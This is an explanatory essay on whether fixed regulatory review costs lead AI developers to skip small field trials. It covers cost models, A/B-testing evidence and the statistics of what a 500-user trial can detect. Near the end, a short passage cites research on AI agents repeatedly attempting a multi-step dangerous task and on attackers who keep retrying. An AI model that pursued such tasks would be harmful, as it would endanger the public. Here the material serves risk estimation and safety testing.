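# Fixed Approval Costs and Small-Scale AI Field Trials

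## What the claim says and how it could be tested

A company that has built a new AI assistant can try it on 500 people first or release it to everyone. Suppose a government body must examine the assistant before anyone outside the company uses it, and the examination costs the company $2 million in paperwork, staff time and fees either way. That is $4,000 per person for a trial with 500 people, but four cents per person for a release to 50 million. If the wider release needs its own examination, a company that runs the trial first also has to pay for a second one.

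The claim is that fixed approval costs lead developers to skip small trials. If so, a rule meant to keep untested systems away from the public would lead to more releases that had not first been tried on a few people. Critics of drug, pesticide and nuclear licensing in the United States made similar arguments around 1980. On the other hand, a regulator can require evidence from a small trial as a condition of approval, and so create trials that companies would never have run. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, but answering it requires more precise definitions of "testing" and "release" than ordinary usage provides.

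### Trials, launches and reviews

A field trial tests a system on real users or in a real setting, within limits on size, place or duration that the developer sets in advance. A launch is a release to everyone the developer wants to reach, with no planned limit, and a direct launch is one with no field trial before it. In a staged release, access widens in steps, and each step depends on the results of the previous one. The first step serves as a field trial, but a field trial need not lead to a second step, because the developer may drop the product after seeing the results.

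AI developers already have many intermediate options between keeping a model in the laboratory and releasing it generally. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises one well-known scale, which runs from fully closed systems through hosted and cloud access to downloadable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and full openness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes beta tests and gated access, in which a fairly small group gets a model before the developer publishes it for anyone to download. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers can use the time between steps to spot misuse, gather data and see whether their safeguards work in practice.

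Pre-deployment review is any outside examination that must, or in practice does, take place before a system reaches users. Part of its cost may grow with the number of users, for instance if the reviewer wants the company to monitor every account. The fixed approval cost is the part that does not shrink when fewer people are exposed to the system. Review delay is the waiting time a review adds, valued at what the sponsor (the company or researcher who runs the trial and applies for permission) loses by waiting. This loss can be large even if the review has no fee.

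The claim also depends on the review trigger, the event that makes a review necessary. A free test on 500 volunteers needs no permission if the trigger is the first sale, but it needs the full review if the trigger is the first outside user. If a single approval covers both the trial and the later launch, the company pays once with or without the trial, so the fee gives it no reason to skip the trial. The claim therefore concerns rules under which running a trial adds a review or adds to one. How large the addition must be before a sponsor gives up the trial depends on what the trial might have revealed, and calculating this requires a formal model.

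An approval requirement triggered by outside users would also not apply to internal field trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes internal deployment, where a developer uses a system itself, from external deployment to private customers or the public. A company can run a field trial of an assistant among its own employees for months without involving an outside user, although employees of an AI company don't represent the public well.

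Laboratory evaluations, unlike field trials, need no users. The developer runs the system on fixed question sets or simulated conversations, or has its own staff try to break it. A company put off field trials by the cost of review may do more of this work, so total testing could rise even as field trials disappear. Laboratory evaluations are a poor substitute if their results do not carry over to real use, and software engineers have long complained that they do not. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how engineers build and maintain such software, cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

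Engineers have three common ways of finding out:

- In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live requests and the company logs its answers, but users go on receiving the old version's answers.
- In a canary release, a small fraction of real traffic goes to the new version, and the company compares quality, speed and cost.
- In an A/B test, different groups of users get different versions, and the company measures the effect on its business.

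A canary release with a limit set beforehand is clearly a field trial. Shadow deployment is harder to classify because the setting is real but no user sees the new system's output. A rule that applies from the first outside user might not cover it.

### Wildavsky and Huber

The argument for small trials as a route to safety owes most to Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, and his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). An early version appears in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated April 1, 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In it, Wildavsky rejected the demand that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. "Trial without error is no trial at all," he wrote. First models are rarely reliable, and people make them safer by running into their faults. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes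 to learn from, so more faults remain.

The book contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them centrally before anyone proceeds. Resilience means letting many people try things and building the capacity to cope with what goes wrong. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) quotes the passage most relevant here, that "one must sample the unknown in small doses" to keep a society's coping mechanisms in working order. Wildavsky also saw that a regulator can have an effect without forbidding anything. Raising the cost of trying something new makes people depart less often from past practice, so any hazards in that practice continue to do harm.

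The part of the claim about cost comes from Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), which observes that US law handles old and new risks by different procedures. Agencies set standards for old risks, such as cars or coal smoke. A firm can carry on until the agency issues a rule, and the agency must produce the evidence for it. Agencies screen new risks, such as a new drug, pesticide or reactor. The firm must first get permission and prove that its product is acceptable, and the agency can refuse simply because it does not know enough.

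Screening makes the applicant pay for information. In Huber's example, a pesticide maker that must spend $20 million on tests for a licence but expects to make only $19 million from the product will never apply, however safe the pesticide is. No record shows a refusal, and the people who would have benefited do not know that they lost anything. Huber thought this explained why legislators considered screening cheap. Delay also costs the applicant money, because returns on its research come later while its patents run down.

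Huber wrote that getting approval for one 1,000-megawatt power plant will certainly cost less than getting it for two 500-megawatt plants. He argued that reactors grow bigger and pesticides less specific because there are "economies of scale in paying the price of being screened". The logic is sound as far as it goes, but it is weak evidence because Huber gave no figures to separate the effect of licensing from the ordinary engineering reasons for building large plants.

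Neither of these arguments compares a trial on 500 people with a launch to 50 million. Huber was writing about the size of the finished product, and Wildavsky about small organisations, which he expected to lose ground to larger competitors because of the cost of guarding against every risk. The arguments extend naturally to AI trials, because a trial is small and has little revenue to set against a fixed cost. But a trial is also a step towards a launch, and a sponsor may pay heavily for a trial that earns nothing if it expects the launch to repay the cost. A pesticide that can earn only $19 million has no larger launch to follow that could repay the cost of its approval.

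### When trial and error fails

The standard reply is that trial and error suits only some kinds of error. In *Political Theory and Public Policy*, Robert Goodin rejects the view that public policy can do without theory and simply emerge through trial and error. He had made the same point against nuclear power in a 1980 article, "No Moral Nukes". He argues that the method works only where errors are small, quickly noticed and reversible. If an error is large, the harm may outweigh the value of what people learn from it. If it is noticed slowly, everyone has been exposed by the time people learn of it, and if it is irreversible, they learn too late to undo it.

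Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, found the same trouble with environmental hazards. Some environmental policies are "trials" on the entire globe. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to recover. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. They also pointed out that the United States had more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use, too many for anyone to watch them all for signs of error. They still supported trying new things, but recommended precautions to limit the damage and active testing wherever possible, so that society need not wait for harm to reveal a mistake.

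This reply is a stronger objection to launches than to field trials. A test on 500 people meets the condition of smallness by design, unless the harm can spread beyond the participants, as it can with a released organism or leaked model weights. Someone who accepts Goodin's conditions therefore has a reason to want small trials before large releases, and to worry about a rule that makes those trials too expensive. The condition of speed is harder to satisfy. If dependence on a chatbot takes a year to form, a one-month trial cannot show it, however small the trial is.

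By Short's account, Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict what is coming and also know what to do about it. Short still thought him too confident. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms for society as a whole and paid little attention to who bore the errors. Short also pointed out that many "new" hazards came to light only through careful monitoring, some of it by governments more active than Wildavsky liked. Likewise, people learn from a field trial only if somebody measures the results, and an outside reviewer may be the one who insists on it.

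A direct launch is also an experiment, so it has the same problem. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that introducing any technology with little operating experience behind it is a social experiment, because surprises remain likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. He starts from David Collingridge's dilemma that people can change a technology early on, when they do not know its effects, but find it hard to change by the time they do. One response is to introduce the technology gradually and monitor it, an approach Van de Poel traces to Karl Popper's piecemeal social engineering, Charles Lindblom's case for small steps, and John Dewey. On this view, the company with the new assistant is choosing between an experiment on 500 people, which it can design to learn from, and one on 50 million, which it probably has not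 designed.

### What to count

If fixed approval costs discourage small trials, the effect should appear in at least one of four places.

| Outcome | What the claim predicts | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of field trials | Fewer | Sponsors relabel trials as internal tests |
| Participants per trial | More, as sponsors spread the cost | Reviewers may cap the size of a trial |
| Share of launches with a field trial before them | Lower | Review may also stop launches, which changes the base |
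| Where trials take place | A move to places with lighter review | A national count cannot tell a move from a loss |

The number of field trials can fall while the share of launches preceded by one rises. Suppose a country has 100 launches a year, 40 of them after a field trial. The year after a new review rule takes effect, it has 60 launches, 30 of them after a trial. The number of trials that led to a launch has fallen by a quarter, but the share of launches with a trial behind them has risen from 40 to 50 percent. A critic of the rule could cite the first figure and a defender the second, and both would be accurate. Trials that move abroad raise a similar problem. The country that made the rule loses them, but the world still learns as much as before, though perhaps about different users.

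Much of the published argument relies on a fifth number, the count of approved products, which measures none of the other four. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues that regulation reduces innovation less than its opponents say, notes that the median time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 while total approvals rose. That is good evidence that the agency can review finished drugs faster without approving fewer, but it is not evidence about trials. If sponsors ran thirty small trials one year and abandoned five products because of the results, then ran ten large trials the next year and abandoned none, ten other products could still be approved in each year. The approval count does not reflect trials that stop a bad product, which is perhaps the most useful thing a trial can do, or trials that sponsors considered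 but never ran.

No known study of AI measures any of the four outcomes before and after a review requirement. The nearest work, *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), is theoretical. It uses a game between a defender and an attacker to compare a public release with a limited pre-release that gives defenders a new model first. It applies the game to Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, and runs 150 random draws for each model transition to see how often the pre-release is better. The paper calculates which release would be better under the game's assumptions, but does not count the trials that companies run.

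The claim is hard to test partly because companies run canary releases and A/B tests on their own systems as routine engineering and have little reason to publish a list of them. The US reviews of frontier models in 2026 are also very recent. A proper test would need a register of field trials from the years before and after a new rule, including trials that led nowhere. It would also need a comparison with similar developers not covered by the rule.

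## How fixed costs and delay change the choice between a trial and a launch

A sponsor with a finished AI product can apply for permission to launch it and wait for approval, or it can first apply for permission to run a field trial and then apply to launch only if the trial reveals no serious problems. Review adds to the cost of both options, so whether it pushes the sponsor towards a direct launch depends on when in the process the sponsor is charged.

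### The two-step choice

Suppose the product is bad with probability *p*, and launching a bad product costs the sponsor *L* in refunds, repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. A trial costs *c* to run. It detects a bad product with probability *d* and never flags a good one as bad. Review costs *T* before the trial and *F* before the launch, counting fees, paperwork and review delay. The sponsor abandons any product the trial flags as bad.

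On the direct route the sponsor always pays for the launch review and has a chance *p* of a bad launch, so its expected cost is

*F* + *pL*

On the other route it pays *c* + *T* at the start. The chance that the product is bad and the trial catches it is *pd*, so the sponsor goes on to pay *F* with probability 1 − *pd*. It still has a bad launch with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The expected cost is

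*c* + *T* + (1 − *pd*)*F* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Earnings from a good product are the same either way and drop out of the comparison. Subtracting one line from the other, a trial first is better than a direct launch when

*pd*(*L* + *F*) > *c* + *T*

The two review charges pull in opposite directions. *F* is on the left because a trial that catches a bad product saves the sponsor the cost of a launch review. A charge on the launch alone therefore favours trials, though only weakly, since each dollar of it counts for *pd* dollars. A charge on the trial counts against the trial in full. If both reviews cost the same amount *F*, the condition becomes

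*pdL* > *c* + *F*(1 − *pd*)

and because *pd* is usually small, nearly the whole cost of the extra review weighs against the trial.

In an invented but plausible example, one product in ten is bad, a trial catches 60 percent of the bad ones, and a bad launch costs $40 million. The trial then prevents an expected loss of $2.4 million. Running it costs $200,000, and each day of waiting costs $100,000 in idle staff, rented computers and lost sales.

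| Review delay | Expected cost of direct launch | Expected cost of trial first | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0m | $1.8m | Trial, by $2.2m |
| 14 days at each step | $5.4m | $4.5m | Trial, by $0.9m |
| 30 days at each step | $7.0m | $7.6m | Direct launch, by $0.6m |
| 30 days before the launch only | $7.0m | $4.6m | Trial, by $2.4m |
| 30 days before the trial only | $4.0m | $4.8m | Direct launch, by $0.8m |

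If both steps require the same review, the sponsor switches to a direct launch when each review takes more than about 23 days. Applying the $2 million examination from the opening example at both steps falls just short of that threshold, so the trial is still worth about $0.3 million more than a direct launch.

The condition does not include the number of participants. The sponsor compares the whole fixed charge with the loss it expects the trial to prevent, so it has no reason to care that the charge per participant is far higher for a small trial than for a launch. Size matters only indirectly, because a larger trial costs more to run and may catch more problems.

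The charge also changes which products get a trial. The sponsor runs one if it thinks the chance that the product is bad is more than about 6 percent with 14-day reviews, or about 12 percent with 30-day reviews. The first trials to disappear are therefore for products that their makers believe are safe, and makers are often wrong. According to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, a paper on the testing system for Microsoft's search engine Bing, tests there stopped many harmful features that important people in the company had been excited about.

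The example favors trials by assuming that they barely delay the launch. At $100,000 a day, a cost of $0.2 million allows for only two days of waiting, so the trial has to run while the sponsor is preparing the launch. If the launch must wait two weeks for the results, *c* rises to $1.6 million. Without any review, the trial is still better than direct launch by $0.8 million, but with 14-day reviews at each step, direct launch is better by about $0.5 million. For a sponsor racing competitors, the length of the trial may matter as much as the length of the review.

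It also understates the value of a trial, because the sponsor's only response to a bad result is to drop the product. A sponsor that can fix the fault and launch a month later gains more from finding it.

The example also assumes that the launch review catches no bad products. If it caught half of them, a trial could prevent only half as much loss, and with 14-day reviews the sponsor would be about $0.3 million better off skipping the trial. Five percent of its products would then reach the public in a bad state. With an equally long review that caught nothing, the sponsor would run the trial, and the figure would be 4 percent. A trial followed by the better review would lower it to 2 percent, but the sponsor would not choose that combination unprompted.

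### Harm to other people

So far, *L* has covered only the sponsor's losses. Suppose a bad launch also does $60 million of harm to people whom the sponsor never compensates. The total loss is then $100 million, and the trial prevents an expected $6 million of it. When everyone's losses are included, the trial is worth about $4.5 million with 14-day reviews and $3.0 million with 30-day reviews, and it remains worthwhile until each review takes 62 days. The sponsor considers only its own losses and gives up the trial at 23 days, so when reviews take between 23 and 62 days, it skips a trial that would have benefited society.

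That range shrinks if delay also harms users. If they lose a further $100,000 for every day without a good product, the trial stops being worthwhile for society at about 31 days rather than 62. Harm to the trial's participants hardly changes the result, at least if harm is proportional to the number of users, because 500 people are only 0.001% of 50 million.

If courts hold the sponsor liable for the full $100 million after a bad launch, its calculation matches society's, provided that both agree on the chance of a bad product. But if the sponsor thinks that chance is 5 percent when it is actually 10 percent, then with 30-day reviews it will still launch directly, because it calculates that a direct launch is worth $0.1 million more than running a trial first.

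Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach the same conclusion in a fuller model. A developer chooses how many households get an AI system in a first period, learns something about its harms, and decides in a second period whether to release or withdraw it. A tax equal to the harm done produces the right amount of testing when the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs. The tax fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator, because they expect to pay less than they will. Basing the tax on expected harm doesn't solve the problem, because the regulator would need to know what the developer privately believes, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles prefer compulsory beta tests followed by a second decision on release.

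Their model is less favourable to the claim about fixed costs. A developer that expects an immediate full release to be profitable skips the beta test. It runs one only when it expects an immediate full release to lose money but hopes to learn that the system is safe enough. In such cases some testing is always worthwhile, because the first few users provide so much information. Guerreiro and colleagues leave out fixed costs of testing to keep the model simple, but they note that such costs would create a group of systems that developers neither test nor release. For these systems, the fixed cost leads the developer to abandon the product rather than launch it without a test.

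Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different result from the two-step model because they assume that a developer can reverse a full release in the second period. Releasing to everyone then brings in both revenue and information, so a developer that finds the immediate odds favorable has no use for a smaller test. In the two-step model, a bad launch costs *L* at once, so a developer that finds the odds favorable may still want to try the product on 500 people first. The claim that fixed costs produce direct launches therefore applies to products that a sponsor would be willing to launch untested and whose failure would be expensive to undo. The same costs reduce the number of products that nobody would launch untested.

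### Compulsory trials and abandoned products

A sponsor will abandon a product if the cheapest permitted route costs more than it expects the product to earn. Without any review, the sponsor in the example would take a product through a trial if its expected earnings were above $1.8 million. With 30-day reviews at both steps and both routes open, it launches directly if expected earnings are above $7.0 million and otherwise abandons the product. The reviews therefore cause it to abandon products with expected earnings between $1.8 million and $7.0 million. Huber's pesticide was such a case, because its tests cost more than it could earn.

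Now suppose the law forbids a launch without a trial. Sponsors of products with expected earnings above $7.6 million run a trial they would otherwise have skipped. Products with expected earnings between $7.0 million and $7.6 million, which would have gone straight to launch, are abandoned. On these numbers, the prohibition adds many trials and eliminates few products beyond those already lost to the cost of review.

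Under such a rule, every launch would follow a field trial. The total number of trials could still be higher or lower than without review, because the rule adds no trials of products that sponsors have already abandoned. A compulsory trial would eliminate few AI products if most are worth tens of millions of dollars to their makers, but it would eliminate the majority if most are small projects worth two or three million.

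### Bundling changes into fewer reviews

AI companies usually change a product's model, instructions and safeguards throughout the year. If each change needs a review, they can save money by submitting several changes together. A shop faces a similar problem when it decides how many boxes to order at a time and every delivery costs the same, however many boxes it contains. The economic order quantity, the formula used for this problem in inventory management, also applies to reviews.

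Let a company make *D* changes a year, evenly spaced, and submit them in bundles of *Q*. It then needs *D*/*Q* reviews, at a yearly cost of *DF*/*Q*. Meanwhile finished changes wait for their bundle to fill. On average half a bundle is waiting, and if holding one change back for a year costs *h*, the waiting costs *hQ*/2 a year. Larger bundles reduce the first cost and raise the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

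*Q* = √(2*DF*/*h*)

The square root means that quadrupling the cost of a review doubles the best bundle size. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a year and loses $40,000 for each change it holds back for a year. If a review costs $10,000, the company should bundle 10 changes and apply 20 times a year. At $40,000 a review, it should bundle 20 and apply 10 times. At $1 million, it should bundle 100 and apply twice a year. The average finished change would then wait three months before its review began, and some of those changes could be safety fixes.

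Bundling also makes each launch riskier, although the total number of bad changes stays the same. If one change in a hundred is bad and the changes are independent, a bundle of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of containing a bad one, a bundle of 20 about 18 percent, and a bundle of 100 about 63 percent. When a large bundle goes wrong, the company then has to find out which change was responsible.

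Delay alone need not lead a company to bundle changes. If a review takes 30 days but requires no money or staff time, and the reviewer can handle any number of applications at once, the company gains nothing by bundling, since every change waits 30 days whether it is submitted alone or with others. Bundles grow when each application costs money or takes staff time, or when the reviewer accepts only one at a time. With one application at a time, about 16 of the company's 200 yearly changes would accumulate during each review.

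Phone apps offer a rough check, because for years Apple reviewed app updates before release and Google did not. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Developers Are Using Updates to Resurrect iOS Apps* describes a six-month study of the top 1,000 apps in five European countries, which found that updates came an average of 28 days apart on Google's store and 59 days apart on Apple's. The researchers suggested that Google's pace was faster because it had no quality review. If everything else were equal, the formula would imply that putting an update through Apple's store cost a developer about four times as much.

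The published article, *Updates Management in Mobile Applications* (2018), mainly compares how much an update raises downloads in each store. It attributes the gap between the stores partly to quality checks and partly to systematic differences between their apps and developers. Those differences could also explain some of the gap in timing. Developers may have updated more often on Google's store because they had shipped more faults there.

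### Many small tests or a few large ones

The two-step model covers one product at a time. A company with hundreds of ideas and a limited number of users must also decide how many ideas to test and how many users to give each one. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that whether many small experiments beat a few large ones depends on whether most of the gain comes from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes.

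A draft of the article, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues' *A/B Testing* (2018), sets out the mathematics and the data. It models a firm with several ideas, each with an unknown true effect on some measure of quality. The firm divides its users among the ideas to estimate each effect, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users *n*. It then adopts every idea whose expected effect is positive, given the result and its experience of earlier ideas. The average idea is slightly harmful, so the firm does not adopt untested ideas.

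The chance of an effect larger than *x* falls off as *x* to the power −*α*, so very large effects are more common when *α* is small. Effects more than twice a given large size are one-sixteenth as common as effects above that size if *α* is 4, and almost half as common if *α* is 1.15. In the second case, a handful of ideas can outweigh all the rest, and statisticians say the distribution has fat tails.

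The dividing line is at *α* = 3, and the draft gives a short argument for this. If the firm adopts only ideas whose measured effect is at least five standard errors above zero, it will almost certainly find every idea whose true effect is more than about seven standard errors. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers that threshold. The total value of the ideas above the threshold grows as *n* to the power (*α* − 1)/2.

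When *α* is 3, that power is 1, and doubling the users doubles the value. When *α* is larger, value at first grows faster than the number of users, so a firm short of users should concentrate them on a few ideas. When *α* is smaller, value grows more slowly than the number of users, so the firm should spread them over more ideas. A small test is enough to detect an enormous success, and the subtler effects that only a large test can detect add little value.

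Azevedo and colleagues then estimated *α* from 1,466 experiments at Bing, averaging about 19 million users and 11 days each. They kept only tests of similar kinds of change on English-speaking users in the United States, and excluded those with signs of technical problems, because a few faulty experiments could make the tails look fat. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, the estimate of *α* was 1.15. The estimates for the other three short-run measures were also well below 3.

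At Bing, a test with 1 million users would have kept 75 percent of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20 percent more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the expected gain by about 18 percent, assuming the extra ideas were as good as the existing ones. This was realistic because in some parts of Bing about a fifth of ideas failed an offline screening that seemed to predict little about their real effect.

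Evidence for the result comes from more than one company, though all are large online platforms. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) used a revised Bing estimate of about 1.31 and cited evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay. A later version of the main article, quoted in the blog post *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributed 74.8 percent of Bing's historical gains to the best 2 percent of ideas.

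All of this assumes that the only cost of a test is the users it occupies. The draft argues that adding costs would not change its main message, but a fixed charge per test reduces the return from many small tests more than the return from one large test. Let *v* be the expected gain from testing one idea on 20 million users, and *K* the fixed charge per test. One large test yields *v* − *K*. Based on the Bing figures, twenty tests of 1 million users each, all on different ideas, yield roughly 15*v* − 20*K*. The small tests remain the better choice until *K* reaches about 74 percent of *v*.

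That limit is high relative to the value of a test but low in dollars. By the draft's rough conversion, *v* was worth about $460,000 in revenue a year, so a charge of more than about $340,000 per test would eliminate the advantage of small tests if the gains lasted one year. Even with a large test, a $2 million charge would take more than four years of gains to repay. *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, reports that Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year and lists low overhead as a condition for working this way. At $2 million each, those experiments would cost more than $20 billion a year.

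The same chapter describes a simple change to Bing's advertisements that went untested for months and turned out to be worth over $100 million a year. Successes of that size came only once every few years. A firm that ran a tenth as many tests would probably wait decades for the next one, unless it could guess which ideas were worth testing, and people at Bing were bad at guessing this.

If large successes are rarer than at Bing, very small tests have little value even without a fixed charge. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) solves the case in which effects follow a bell curve. In its example, a firm with 1,000 branches considers a change that it expects to reduce revenue by 5 percent, give or take 5 points. If testing in every branch would cost 1 percent of revenue, and smaller tests cost proportionally less, the best test covers 110 branches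 and adds 0.16 percent to revenue. If a full test would cost 5 percent, the best choice is not to test.

This example qualifies the earlier prediction that fixed costs lead to larger trials. If a fixed charge added to the 110-branch test is below 0.16 percent of revenue, the best size is still 110 branches, because the charge doesn't change what another branch costs or how much the firm learns from it. Above 0.16 percent, the firm drops the test. So for a single trial with no shortage of participants, a fixed charge affects whether the trial takes place but doesn't change its best size. Trials get larger when several ideas compete for the same limited pool of users and the charge makes the firm test fewer ideas, or when the firm bundles changes into one trial.

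Even with a bell curve, many small tests can be the best plan if the pool of users is big enough. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, applied the model to Netflix, whose tests typically had several million users. With 250 million users to allocate and no fixed cost per test, the best plan was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did, each much smaller. They then added a fixed cost per test that they called economically significant, and also tried five and ten times that cost. In every case, the best number of tests was at least several times what Netflix was running. They did not give the cost in dollars, so the cost of a government review could be well outside the range they tried. They also noted that tests bring less visible burdens, such as the growing complexity of a platform with many versions running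 at once.

The Bing and Netflix calculations treat a firm as one person who wants the best outcome. In practice, the engineers who propose an idea often want it launched. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) points out that this line of research largely leaves such motives aside. An expensive review gives those engineers a respectable argument for skipping the trial, so a charge may have a larger effect than the models predict.

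Applying the Bing result to AI safety requires even more caution. Azevedo and colleagues warned against extending their estimates to smaller or newer products, which would include an AI assistant in its first year. Their tests also measured average improvements across all users. A trial with few users can easily detect a change that greatly improves the average search, but not a fault that seriously harms one user in a million, however fat the tails are.

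Bing's two measures of users' long-run engagement, which engineers considered more important but found very hard to shift, had estimated *α* values of 3.8 and 4.0, in the range where a few large tests are better. If the harms of AI assistants also build up slowly, the most useful trials would be few and large, and a fixed charge would hinder them less than it would hinder the thousands of quick tests that companies run to improve their products.

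## What a small trial can detect and when it can be undone

Suppose the trial of the AI assistant goes ahead, and after a month none of the 500 users has come to harm. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the company still could not rule out that the assistant harms one user in 170. At that rate, a launch to 50 million people would harm about 300,000.

### The rule of three

The figure comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant harms any one user, and suppose that harm to one user has no bearing on harm to the next. Each user escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

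(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The approximation works for more than about 30 patients, and the exact formula works for any number. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give an example with seven patients. Up to 31 percent of patients who start on the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and all seven keep their hearing, doctors can be 90 percent confident that the rate of hearing loss with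 the treatment is below 31 percent.

Seven patients are enough there because the harm is so common. Rarer harms need much larger trials.

| Harm strikes one user in | Chance of at least one case among 500 users | Users needed to rule it out | People harmed in a launch to 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 300 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 3,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 300,000 | 500 |
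| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3,000,000 | 50 |

The 60 percent detection rate assumed in the two-step model therefore fits a fault that affects about one user in 550, provided that somebody recognises the fault from a single case.

Counting conversations instead of users gives a larger sample, but it is only valid for some problems. If each of the 500 users holds 20 conversations a day for 30 days, the company sees 300,000 conversations. This lets it put an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of a fault that strikes conversations at random, such as a garbled answer. The bound doesn't apply to a harm that depends on who the user is, because 600 conversations with one person prone to delusions add only one such person to the sample.

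The rule also covers only harm that somebody looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a report lists zero harms, and how many patients it covered and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which advises drug safety staff, points out that the same arithmetic applies to subgroups. If 50 of the 500 users are teenagers and no harm is found among them, the upper bound on the rate of harm for teenagers is 6 percent.

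However, 3/*n* is an upper bound, not a best guess. If a developer began by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then after 500 clean results it would expect a rate of about 1 in 500, a third of the bound. Most developers know more than that from earlier versions of the product. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using all such knowledge and warn that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. For an AI developer, the difficulty is judging how far experience with the last version applies to the next.

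### Common faults, rare harms and attackers

A trial with 500 users is a good way to find ordinary problems. If one user in twenty misreads a button and sends a private draft to the wrong person, about 25 people will do so during the trial. The sponsor's staff will make mistakes too, perhaps giving the assistant access to the wrong database or ignoring complaints, and they can correct these while few people depend on the product. Laboratory tests miss many of these problems because the people who write them know how the system is supposed to work.

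The trial is much worse at showing how the assistant treats people in unusual mental states. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of the chatbot's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are rates of distress among users, not of harm caused by ChatGPT. A one-week trial with 500 typical users would have about a 70 percent chance of including nobody in the first group and a 47 percent chance of including nobody in the second.

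Laboratory tests are better suited to rare cases because researchers can select for them. OpenAI ran its models on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, chosen because the models were likely to handle them badly. A field trial would need about 1.4 million participants to include, by chance, 1,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania in one week.

Even when a trial finds a case of harm, the product may not have caused it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed to follow 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size. An AI trial that looks for depression or job loss needs a comparison group for the same reason.

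A developer may also worry about kinds of failure nobody has thought of. In a standard estimate from 1953, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 500 test sessions produce five kinds of failure that each occurred once, there is about a 1 percent chance that the next session will produce a new kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. In the basic version, the test tasks must resemble those in real use. They also adapted the method for cases where the differences are known, but a developer testing a new kind of product may not know them.

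Small samples can contain signs of some rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when the model had so far answered it safely. From the riskiest questions in a small set, they forecast the worst risks in sets up to a thousand times larger. Going from 500 users to 50 million is a 100,000-fold increase, a hundred times beyond that range, so a 500-user trial would leave a large gap even if the method worked as well outside the laboratory.

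Attackers are a harder problem because they can keep trying. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 5,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents attempting a dangerous task with several steps, but its reasoning applies equally well to human attackers. In the paper's example, testers try each of four steps ten times and fail every time. These results are enough to conclude that the risk of the agent completing the task stays below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

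Finally, some effects appear only when many people use a product. If an assistant gives all its users the same tip about a share, 500 users will not move the price, but 50 million might. A small trial also gives criminals little reason to design an attack on the product, so its participants may face fewer attacks than later users.

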